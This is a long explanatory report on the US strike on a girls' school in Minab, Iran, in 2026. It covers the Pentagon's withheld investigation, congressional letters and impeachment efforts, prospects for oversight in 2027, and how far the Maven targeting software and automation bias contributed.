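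There was no release in September, and House members wrote again in October. When Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth on 9 November, the Pentagon still said the investigation was ongoing and had not formally accepted responsibility. No release, admission or written reply had surfaced by early December.

### What officials said about AI

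Officials have been willing to discuss AI in the war as a whole. When a reporter asked at the 4 March briefing whether the campaign used fully autonomous weapons or other AI tools, Hegseth said there were many autonomous systems and drones with "smart AI aspects to them", most of which he could not discuss. Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools", with humans deciding what to shoot. On 13 March, at the briefing where he announced the school investigation, Hegseth said the military was employing "every tool of AI, of cyber, of space" against Iran.

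The Pentagon has been silent on the school. By 6 March it had refused to say whether an AI system had suggested the target, according to Futurism. When The Washington Post (2026) asked about AI's role in the strike for its 11 March report, the question went to CENTCOM, which declined to comment. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation either way later that month. Hegseth has come closest to answering since then on 30 April, when he assured Rounds that humans stay in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions. His assurance describes a policy but does not establish what happened with this target.

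The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to keep the details of its targeting software from Iran. It is harder to see what Iran would learn from a yes or no on whether the software was used to target a single building, particularly after Congress was told in May that Maven had helped strike thousands of targets. The refusal is not evidence that AI was at fault, because the military also will not say whose missile hit the school.

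### The reasons for silence, and the record from Kunduz and Kabul

Officials have given several reasons for withholding what they know. Hawkins said in March that he would not comment further "to preserve the integrity of the investigative process". Hegseth said thorough investigations take time, and Cooper said this investigation was more complex than most because of the missile base. By July, the officials' explanation was that the mistakes went back years.

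These are reasons to take care over a full report, but they give the Pentagon little reason to avoid saying whose missile it was. Its history shows that it can identify who was responsible for a strike without first completing a full report.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for most of an hour. The Spokesman-Review puts the dead at about 30, while Doctors Without Borders, which ran the hospital, later counted 42. Three days after the attack, the American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that US forces had struck the hospital by mistake. The investigation continued after his admission and found that the troops had not known they were firing at a medical facility. The military disciplined 16 people, but senior officials concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.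 The military published a redacted report the following April, almost seven months after the strike.

The Kunduz timeline supports the Pentagon on one point, since a seven-month investigation of the Minab strike would have lasted until the end of September 2026, past all three deadlines. But in 2015 the commander took only three days to say that the United States was responsible. After the Minab strike, the initial review took six days, and eight months later the United States had still not publicly admitted responsibility.

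Smith's claim that the military used to admit mistakes quickly fits Kunduz better than Kabul. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other people. US forces had mistaken the aid worker for a militant with a car full of explosives. The Pentagon at first defended the strike. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, only after several news organizations had published investigations showing what had gone wrong.

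Military investigators in the Kabul case finished their report within days, but the Pentagon released only one page of findings. Similarly, by March 2026 CENTCOM had still not published detailed findings on a 2023 strike in Syria that killed a shepherd whom US forces had mistaken for a senior al-Qaeda leader. It had conducted a 15-6 investigation and acknowledged the error after The Washington Post looked into the strike.

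The Pentagon was thus withholding reports before Hegseth took office and before this war. In the Kabul and Syria cases, the press established many of the facts and the military then admitted them. Journalists and researchers have done the same for Minab, using satellite images, video and leaks from inside the military, but the military has still not admitted the strike. One difference is that the president had already publicly blamed the other side. An official who admitted the strike would be contradicting him, which may be why even Hegseth's March announcement stopped just short of an admission.

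The full Kabul report came out in January 2023, about 16 months after the strike, because The New York Times sued for it. The same interval would put the release of the Minab report at the end of June 2027.

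## What did Congress do after the deadlines passed?

After the March deadlines passed, Democrats first turned to the Republicans who controlled the hearing schedule. A week after the House deadline, Adam Smith and every other Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee wrote to its chair, Mike Rogers. According to the committee's Democrats, they wanted the Pentagon to testify about the war immediately and "in an open setting". Hegseth appeared a month later, on 29 April, two months into the war, at a hearing that AP says was about the 2027 military budget. Members could ask about the school, but they had to use the same hearing to cover a $1.5 trillion spending request.

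By the summer Democrats had gone back to writing letters, but they were asking for different things.

### The July letter

On 13 July Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and 24 other Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper. In the text posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they made four requests, all due within a week:

1. Finish the investigation and give Congress the complete report without redactions.
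2. Provide an unclassified version that the public can read.
3. Submit a plan naming the specific changes that will prevent another such strike.
4. Brief Congress on the investigation and on those changes.

Twenty-five senators signed, down from 46 in March, and again none were Republicans. The signers included Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee.

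In March, the senators' first question was whether US forces had carried out the strike. By July, they had learned from the press that the investigating general had submitted a report. Their July requests didn't repeat the question and make sense only if the United States was responsible, although the senators still wrote "reportedly" and "if accurate". The Office of Senator Cortez Masto's *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing* (2026) called the strike "the U.S.'s bombing of an Iranian elementary school" without qualification.

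The Pentagon can keep answering "we are investigating" when asked who was responsible, but if a report exists and Congress asks for it, officials have to explain why they are withholding it. The senators weakened their request for the report by asking the Pentagon to "promptly finalize" the investigation, which conceded that it might not be finished. The Pentagon replied through the press that the investigation was ongoing. The senators would have done better to request the report as the general submitted it in April, along with any later changes. Reviewers can have good reasons for correcting a draft, and with both versions Congress could judge whether these reviewers did.

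The request for a prevention plan was mostly new. It may also have been the easiest for the Pentagon to meet, since a command can change how it checks old targets without saying publicly whose missile hit the school.

The senators also wrote that, if the reports were true, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. They presumably meant the US bombing of the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad that February, which killed about 400 people.

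The senators had asked about AI in March, but the July letter does not mention it. Its closest reference is a passing mention of "technical safeguards". AI probably seemed less important by July because the leaks were then about an out-of-date database and the people who had failed to correct it. The full report might still cover AI, but only if the general looked into it, and the senators did not ask whether the general had.

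### The October letter

House Democrats wrote to Hegseth again after another strike. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in the town of Kuhestak killed five people, including boys aged four and 16, and injured dozens. Ansari, Jacobs and Crow, who had led the March House letter, sent the new one on 8 October with a deadline of 26 October. The copy from the Office of Representative Crow (2026) has more than 50 signers, including Adam Smith and Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee.

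Their account of Kuhestak relies on The Washington Post, which reported that Navy aircraft had launched six weapons at a communications complex near the house and that one had missed. An official familiar with the operations told the Post there was a "high likelihood" that the United States was responsible. Vice President JD Vance said he was skeptical but acknowledged that the incident was under investigation.

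The letter also covers a strike that hit a youth sports hall in Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, killing 21 people, seven of them children. The Pentagon has denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike, which it has not done for Minab. Weapons experts say the damage in Lamerd matches an American Precision Strike Missile.

The House members asked six questions:

- **Kuhestak, the strike.** Did US forces carry it out? If so, what was the target, how much risk to civilians did planners expect, and what did they do to reduce it?
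- **Kuhestak, the investigation.** Has a formal one begun? If so, when did it start, who is running it, is the investigating officer independent of the chain of command, and when will it end?
- **Minab.** What is the status of the investigation? On what date will Congress get the full findings, and on what date will the public get the unclassified ones?
- **Lamerd.** What did each stage of the Pentagon's review find, and did later information change the result?
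- **Targeting.** What has the Pentagon changed since Minab to protect civilians?
- **The totals.** How many reviews, assessments and investigations of civilian harm in Iran has the military opened, and how many has it finished?

The Minab question is better than the earlier ones because an official has to give dates to answer it, and everyone can then see whether he meets them. Cooper promised in May to publish the findings but gave no date, so nobody can say he has broken that promise.

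In their question about Lamerd, the House members asked separately about each stage of the Pentagon's process. The military first reviews whether US forces could have been involved. A civilian harm assessment then determines whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians, and an administrative investigation, such as a 15-6, can follow. Asking about each stage made it harder for the Pentagon to repeat its denial without explaining its basis. If officials ruled out American involvement in the initial review, before the weapons experts had published their analysis, the later stages may never have happened.

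The signers describe the three strikes as part of a pattern. That is fair as a complaint about disclosure, since the Pentagon has not accepted responsibility for any of them, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what went wrong. At Kuhestak a weapon reportedly missed a military target, while at Minab the damage suggests that accurate missiles hit a building that should not have been a target. Better records of where schools are would not have stopped a stray bomb. When asked what it has changed since Minab, the Pentagon might therefore truthfully report improvements that have no bearing on Kuhestak.

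The letter also quotes a Pentagon reply to the House members' March letter, which had appeared to go unanswered. In that reply, the Pentagon answered none of the ten questions, but referred to the investigation and said that CENTCOM would "share the results of this investigation with Congress once it is completed". The Pentagon had now made a commitment to Congress as well as to the press, but it decides when the investigation is complete, so it can delay sharing the results for as long as it likes.

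The House members overstated their case when they wrote that the Pentagon "initially denied responsibility for the Minab strike". The denial came from President Trump, who blamed Iran. Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating.

No answer to the October questions had become public by early December.

### The hearing on AI targeting

The October letter did not ask about AI either. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission had held a hearing on the subject three weeks earlier, on 16 September. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings on human rights, but it has no authority to act on legislation and little power over the Pentagon. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat who signed the October letter, and Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican.

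The notice for the hearing, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing, who runs government relations at Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown, deputy director for technology and human rights at Human Rights Watch
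- Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston

No one from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list. Lawmakers could examine the arguments about AI targeting in general, but no witness could say what had happened at Minab.

Witnesses told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Yet officials had given assurances for months that humans always make the final decision.

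The two positions are compatible, because an officer can sign off on a strike without controlling it. To control it, the officer must be able to find out that the target is wrong and stop the attack, which takes time, authority and some information that did not come from the software recommending the strike. An officer who has a minute to judge a set of coordinates, the label "military facility" and a suggested missile can refuse, but has no real basis for doing so. People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias.

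This is a practical worry because the Iran campaign involved more than 13,000 targets within weeks, or hundreds a day. A small group could not look closely at recent imagery of every target, though a large staff working from targets prepared in advance might.

Human rights groups have made a version of this argument since long before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of work on what happens when militaries remove "meaningful human control" from decisions about force. Much of that work concerned autonomous weapons, but Human Rights Watch has also studied the digital tools Israel's military used in Gaza, some of them based on AI. Decision-support systems raise a less obvious problem than autonomous weapons do, because a person is formally in charge throughout.

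The witnesses' argument about speed fits Minab poorly. The school was a fixed site, and the missiles hit it on the first morning of a war that the administration had spent weeks planning, according to the July letter, so someone probably had time to check. The argument about information fits much better. If the person who approved the strike relied on a record that still described the school as part of the base, then approval was no protection, however long it took. But a paper file with the same mistake could have led to the same result. The witnesses' argument is a good reason to doubt that "a human decided" is a sufficient answer, but it is not evidence that AI had a role in this strike.

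The software could also help by comparing an old target record with new satellite images and warning that a soccer pitch had appeared, which a tired analyst might miss. Whether Maven makes the final check better or worse depends on what the military requires of the person doing it. The senators requested the rules for that check in March, and no later letter repeated the request.

### Massie's impeachment articles

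Democrats tried to impeach Hegseth over Minab months before a Republican did. On 15 April Ansari filed six articles of impeachment. In the second, she accused Hegseth of having "authorized, condoned, or failed to prevent" operations that killed large numbers of civilians, and gave the school as an example, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NOTUS reported that she also accused him of obstructing congressional oversight. With Republicans in the majority, the articles had little chance of passing.

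Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced eight articles of impeachment of his own against Hegseth before the House went into recess for the election campaign. He reintroduced them on 9 November, a few days after Republicans lost the midterms. Impeachment is one of the few matters a single member can force onto the House floor against the leadership's wishes. According to Walker (2026), in *Hegseth faces impeachment resolution from a GOP member with little to lose*, reintroducing the articles gave House leaders two legislative days to act.

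Three of the eight articles accuse Hegseth of violating Congress' power over war in Iran. The fourth is about civilian casualties and cites Minab. The other four concern strikes on suspected drug boats, retaliation against Senator Mark Kelly, the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and operations in Yemen. Hegseth dismissed the effort as "noise".

Massie hoped that Republicans who were leaving Congress would support his resolution to impeach Hegseth, asking, "What do they have to lose?" On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to the Judiciary Committee, effectively killing it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*, 2026). Massie was the only Republican who voted with the Democrats. He had said the day before that he would not bring another resolution.

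Four more Republican votes against the referral would have stopped it. That would have moved the House closer to a vote on the articles of impeachment, but would not itself have impeached Hegseth. Removing him would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Massie's resolution took Republican criticism of the strike further than before. Senator Kennedy had apologized for the strike and Senator Rounds wanted a full report, but neither had proposed removing Hegseth. Still, Minab was a small part of Massie's case. In the passage he read on the House floor, he accused Hegseth of carrying out "unlawful orders to initiate war", and he told reporters that a vote to impeach would put "daylight" between Republicans and a failed policy. A member could agree with him about the school and still vote no because they supported the war or thought impeachment was the wrong remedy. The vote is therefore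 a poor guide to how many Republicans want the Pentagon's findings. The Senate's draft NDAA is a better guide, because it would withhold Hegseth's travel money over Minab and came from a Republican-run committee.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January. They will then chair every committee and hold a majority on each, so they can issue subpoenas without Republican support.

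Several committees could demand the Minab findings. The two Armed Services Committees have the most direct claim because they oversee the Pentagon and its combat commands. The House and Senate intelligence committees could ask for the analysts' records because they oversee the Defense Intelligence Agency. The House Oversight Committee can investigate almost any part of the government. Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth expires with the old Congress, so any new attempt would have to start again, normally in the House Judiciary Committee.

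Adam Smith will probably lead the House Armed Services Committee. He chaired it until 2023 and is seeking the post again, according to Sampson's *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (2026). He signed both House letters about the school. The day after the election, he promised "vigorous oversight" of the Pentagon in House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026). He said the war in Iran was "top of mind" and that he wanted more public testimony from senior officials. He also wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations. That would help, because investigating a strike like Minab takes months of reading records and interviewing officers, and the full committee must also write a defense bill every year.

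His statement did not mention Minab, AI or subpoenas. He had been more specific in an interview before the election, saying that a Democratic majority should prioritize a sweeping examination of civilian casualties in the Iran war, including those at the school. He also wanted to know whether the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths was accurate. Any inquiry into the school strike will compete with the items on Smith's list for the new Congress, which include military strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, favoritism in contracts, troops in American cities and the removal of officers for political reasons.

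In the Senate, Reed is next in line to replace Roger Wicker as chair of the Armed Services Committee. He does not appear to have published a similar plan, but he signed the July letter, and the committee could turn the letter's first request into a subpoena with little rewriting.

The Pentagon could not object that the report is classified, because both committees routinely handle classified material. It could still say that the investigation is unfinished, but a committee can demand a draft and question under oath the general who wrote it.

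Enforcing a subpoena would still be slow. The House waited 26 months for its interview with Don McGahn. If a committee issued a subpoena in February 2027 and the Pentagon resisted for as long, Congress would get its answer in April 2029, three months after Trump leaves office. The House would probably have to bring any lawsuit, because the Senate's power to sue is limited.

A committee could also subpoena Palantir for records of how Maven handled the target. A company has less protection against a subpoena than a cabinet department does, and more reason to avoid a fight with Congress. The Pentagon would probably object that the records were classified or belonged to the government.

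Money may be a stronger form of pressure. On 6 November, Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, introduced an interview with Smith about how Democrats would end the war and "defund it if necessary". Democrats could also tie a smaller funding threat to the report, as the Senate's draft NDAA does. Trump could veto a bill containing that threat, but he would also be rejecting the rest of the bill, which is a lot to give up to keep one investigation secret.

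Massie expects the Democrats to be "very vicious", holding hearings and questioning the people who worked with Hegseth. The Pentagon might prefer to publish the findings itself before a committee can choose which parts to make public, though it has given no sign that it plans to.

The new chairs will also have to decide whether to revive the questions about AI that dropped out of the July and October letters. The day before the election, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, proposed questions for Pentagon officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. It makes sense to ask about both together, because officials can answer questions about AI alone by saying that a human approved the strike, and can answer questions about civilian protection alone without mentioning Maven. A committee could start with the written procedures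 for checking AI-generated targets, which the senators requested in March, and then ask the officer who approved the Minab strike whether anyone had followed them.

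## Why was the school struck, and did AI play a part?

American planners probably aimed at the school building on purpose because they believed it still belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images show that the building was once part of the base and later became a school. The rest of this explanation comes almost entirely from unnamed officials, who have told reporters about mistakes going back to at least 2019. They blame outdated records, ignored warnings and haste, and since September some have also blamed too much trust in AI.

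### How a school kept its military label

A wall separated the school from the base in 2016, and the building gradually came to look less military. By 2018 the walls of the girls' yard were pink and those of the boys' yard were blue. In an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, Amnesty International saw people in front of the school and paintwork renewed since September 2024. The base had also gained longer walls, new gates and two probable guard posts. An analyst viewing the site that winter would have seen a guarded compound next to a brightly painted building with its own entrances.

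Forensic Architecture and Sky News published a joint reconstruction on 16 July after more than four months of work. They fitted satellite images, video and survivors' accounts to a three-dimensional model of the site. Forensic Architecture concluded that the compound's work was probably administrative, and it found a cultural center, a supermarket, a car wash and a café close by. These findings are hard to reconcile with Admiral Cooper's description of the site as an active cruise missile base. Cooper may have information that satellite images don't show, but he has not published any evidence for his description.

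The missiles also hit a medical clinic that had been walled off from the base in 2022 or 2023. This suggests that planners were using outdated information about the whole compound, rather than a record that was wrong about one building. The evidence is not conclusive, since planners may have counted the clinic as military because the IRGC's commander-in-chief had opened it in January 2025.

An American analyst reportedly noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst reportedly entered the note in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database, the authoritative store of locations and descriptions from which the military develops its targets. The public knows this only from unnamed officials. The senators repeat the account in their letter of 13 July, posted by the Office of Senator Schiff, but they cite press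 reports, so the letter is not a second source.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the two databases involved, MIDB and its successor, MARS, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The move to MARS is late. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson addressed neither directly and pointed to the thorough work of the assigned analysts. If the story about 2019 is true, the people choosing targets never saw the work of at least one thorough analyst.

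The same press reports say that others reviewed the site several times in later years without changing the entry. No official has explained what those reviews involved. Reviewers may have studied new images of the school and missed what they showed. Or they may have confirmed that the naval base was still there without looking at the building on its edge. That mistake would be easier to make, and a second reviewer could easily repeat it.

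The DIA also did not watch Iran's navy closely, because it had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other priorities such as China, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the same Times report. Either nobody made this check for the school or it was done badly.

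It isn't even clear what was in the entry. One of The Washington Post's unnamed sources said in March that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but not whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. A third recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Later sources, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, said the military had believed the site was a naval base. A large compound could contain all of these, and sources who spoke within two weeks of the strike may have been guessing. The label matters because "naval base" was once true of the building, but no public evidence suggests it was ever a factory, so that label would need a different explanation.

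Israel did not catch the error either. Two Israeli officials told the Post that the Americans had not discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand.

### Ignored warnings and a hurried list

On 7 July CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that users of the Pentagon's target-development platform had ignored its built-in alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. They did so for the sake of "expediency", according to a summary of the account in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

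If staff ignored alerts that records were old, that would be the most damaging part of the story for the Pentagon, because they would have dismissed a problem they had been shown. How damaging depends on how common the alerts were. Ignoring one was reckless if they appeared on only a handful of targets, but if they appeared on half the list, staff may have got used to clicking past them, as nurses do with alarms that go off all day. An alert about the age of a record also doesn't show what is at the site now, so a person who ignored it would have known that the information was old but not that there were children in the building.

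The accounts of haste also come from unnamed officials. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) said in March that officials had reportedly added hundreds of locations to target lists in the weeks before the war. In September, Bloomberg's sources said President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left staff with much less time. But the Democratic senators stress that the administration had weeks to plan.

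Planners could have spent weeks on an early target list and then expanded it in a few days. Staff had weeks to look at a new satellite image if the school's entry was on the list from the start, but they may have had only hours if it was one of the late additions. No official has said when it was added.

### What Maven, Claude and Grok do

Planning a strike on a fixed site begins with intelligence about what is there. Staff then propose the site as a target, check and rank it, match it with a weapon and send it to someone who can approve the attack. Maven can help with most of these steps.

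In the early stages, Maven merges data from many sources, partly through image recognition, which has a poor record. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are old and have little to do with Minab. The leaks describe an outdated written label, and none suggests that software misidentified an image of the school as a barracks.

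Maven then turns possible targets into a proposed list, and Bloomberg's sources say the school was on such a list. The software also helps choose weapons, as Klare reported, but a person approves the strike.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, is a separate product that worked with Maven during the campaign. According to The New York Times, it "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. An officer can still turn a point of interest into a target. Much of the early suspicion fell on Claude, partly because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The Times also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. No published account shows that Claude handled the file on the school, and none attributes any role in the strike to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's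 company xAI.

Officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in the campaign, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven was therefore very likely used in the Minab strike, but this does less to explain why the school was hit, because Maven also supported thousands of strikes that hit their intended targets.

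### How fast the targeting went

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's September report. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this figure. The Decoder reports that the AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but these may not be the same targets that US forces struck.

A figure of 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours has also circulated. Its origin is less clear, but it is consistent with the other figures. After 1,000 targets on the first day, it leaves about 330 a day for the next three. Klare reports that the White House's count on 8 April was more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. The count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 connected with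 Iranian industry.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but nobody had to choose fixed sites such as the school at that rate. Each building may also have counted as a separate target, in which case the Minab compound alone accounted for several. How fast staff compiled and checked the target list is more relevant than the speed of the bombing, and the only evidence of how fast they worked comes from Bloomberg's sources.

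### Did AI pick the school?

Bloomberg published its investigation on 18 September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the information about the site, cuts to civilian-protection staff and an overreliance on AI. They also said that some people at the Pentagon had known within hours that the United States was responsible.

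The most specific claim about AI is that Maven recommended the school as a target. According to Bloomberg's account, as described in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labeled the site an IRGC facility, and Maven then included it among the places it recommended for attack on the first day of the war. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

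In a narrow sense, AI did pick the school, along with many other places. But software that sorts through a list of military sites will return a school if the school is listed as a military site. The error would have started with AI only if Maven had proposed the building without an existing record or misread a correct one. According to the leaks, the military had the site in its files by 2019 and kept reviewing it, which suggests that the error did not start with AI.

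Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is therefore overstated. The Pentagon has not published any findings, about AI or anything else, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, which have now passed.

### Did software carry an old mistake past the people checking it?

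A more modest claim is that the mistake was already in the records, and Maven helped turn it into a strike before anyone noticed. Bloomberg's report seems to use "overreliance" in this sense. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to build and check a list of proposed targets, but with Maven this took minutes. Some people at CENTCOM trusted the recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some of them also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for the school.

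A sensible organization could plausibly fail in this way. If an analyst thinks the software checks for old data, and an officer thinks the analyst has checked, neither will check for it, and both can honestly say they believed it had been done.

CNN's sources, however, said that software did warn users about the old data and that the users ignored it, while Bloomberg's said that users were waiting for a warning that never came. The two accounts may concern different programs, since the summaries of CNN's report do not name Maven as the platform with the alerts. They may also concern different warnings. A program can flag a record as seven years old without detecting that a soccer pitch in a recent image contradicts it. If neither explanation is right, the accounts conflict, and the users in CNN's account trusted the software too little.

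Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault for the strike. The first claim is fair, because the military keeps its own records. The second depends on what Palantir had told the military the software would do, and nobody has published the relevant contracts and training manuals.

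Palantir has since enabled Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM also tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. These changes show that an automatic check was feasible, though they don't prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts generally won't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence. The check might have needed only public data and simple software, since the school had a website. Experts cited by The Decoder suggest comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person.

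More AI could help with overreliance on AI, though it is a slightly strange remedy. A tool that stops a strike until someone has looked at a new image would have been very useful in February. But if the tool raises no flag, staff may take that as proof that the target is sound, which is the habit Bloomberg's sources complained about.

Evidence from other wars does not settle whether Maven makes targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the system has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after new software is introduced can have other causes, such as heavier bombing. Still, it is the Pentagon that says the technology improves targeting, and it has the data to demonstrate this.

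The best argument against blaming speed is that reviewers had years to correct the entry, with no war under way and no president demanding a bigger assault, and did not. Another hour in February might have produced one more review of the same kind. But the earlier reviewers were maintaining a file, perhaps one of thousands about a navy that was a low priority. Someone preparing to strike the building has a much better reason to check a recent image of it.

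### The case that AI made no difference

Several writers had rejected the AI explanation long before Bloomberg's report. On 18 March Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed people. A week later Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argued that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that human choices over many years had led to the deaths. In April the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) made a related case in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, which compares Minab to the American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul. Those strikes killed people who should not have been targets, and officials spoke of tragedy then too.

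They were right, as far as anyone can tell, to reject the claim that Claude chose the school. Their arguments are weaker against the claim that the military relied too heavily on the software. The Pentagon chose to buy a system that builds target lists in minutes and not to require a fresh check of old entries. One can blame the Pentagon for that choice and still think the software made the failure more likely.

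David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told a conference in India on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final call. EconoTimes points out that this was his own assessment, and he did not cite the investigation. Almost nobody with knowledge of the case disputes that a person made the final call, but there is disagreement over what that person knew.

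AI played no causal role if the military would have hit the same building with the same missiles without Maven. That is possible, since planners made a similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999 without any such software. But without Maven, the staff might not have been able to list 1,000 targets for the first day, and they might have left off a building that was once part of a probably administrative compound. Or an officer with a few hours to spare might have checked a recent image.

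The evidence best supports the view that the false label came from people and their databases, and that Maven probably helped it get through the targeting process. Bloomberg's sources are the only ones who claim to know what the review found about AI, so they deserve more weight than outside commentators writing in March. But they are anonymous, and officials at a command under investigation have an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to a contractor, and Palantir has as much reason to shift it back. The logs showing when the school entered Maven's list, who opened the file and for how long would be better evidence than either side's account.

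None of this changes the legal duty to verify a target, but lawyers have started to treat Minab as a test of how well militaries can meet that duty when software does much of the preparation. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes the strain on the law as structural, which would make it a problem for every military that buys such a system.

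### What the UN mission found

On 17 September, the day before Bloomberg's report, a United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Le Poidevin (2026) notes in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* that the mission reached the same conclusion about the sports hall in Lamerd. The mission also found that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity in their crackdown on protesters, which makes it hard to dismiss the mission as biased towards Tehran.

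The UN Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022 to investigate an earlier crackdown. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission's investigators interviewed 73 people for the full report and studied satellite images, videos, photographs and weapon remains. They counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk.

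The mission concluded from this that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on another target. This is its strongest finding, because two direct hits on one building are very unlikely to be an accident. It also fits the leaks, since an old record would have sent accurate missiles to the wrong place. Someone could have intended to hit that building without intending to hit a school.

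The mission found that the United States had acted recklessly, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Negligence means failing to notice a danger that a careful person would have noticed, whereas recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. The mission reasoned that the United States targeted the building without verifying it thoroughly, despite visible signs of a school and knowing that it might be hitting a civilian site.

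That awareness is hard to show. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission had no American evidence about what planners knew, because Washington did not reply to any of its three letters. The closest thing to an official account is Cooper's testimony in May. Shalev writes that Cooper said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But Anzalone describes a correlation with American strikes on nearby military sites, which would be a much weaker admission.

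The mission noted that credible civil society groups considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely cause. Those groups had no access to the Pentagon's files either. The mission's work therefore considerably strengthens the finding about where the missiles were aimed, but adds little to the explanation of why they were aimed there.

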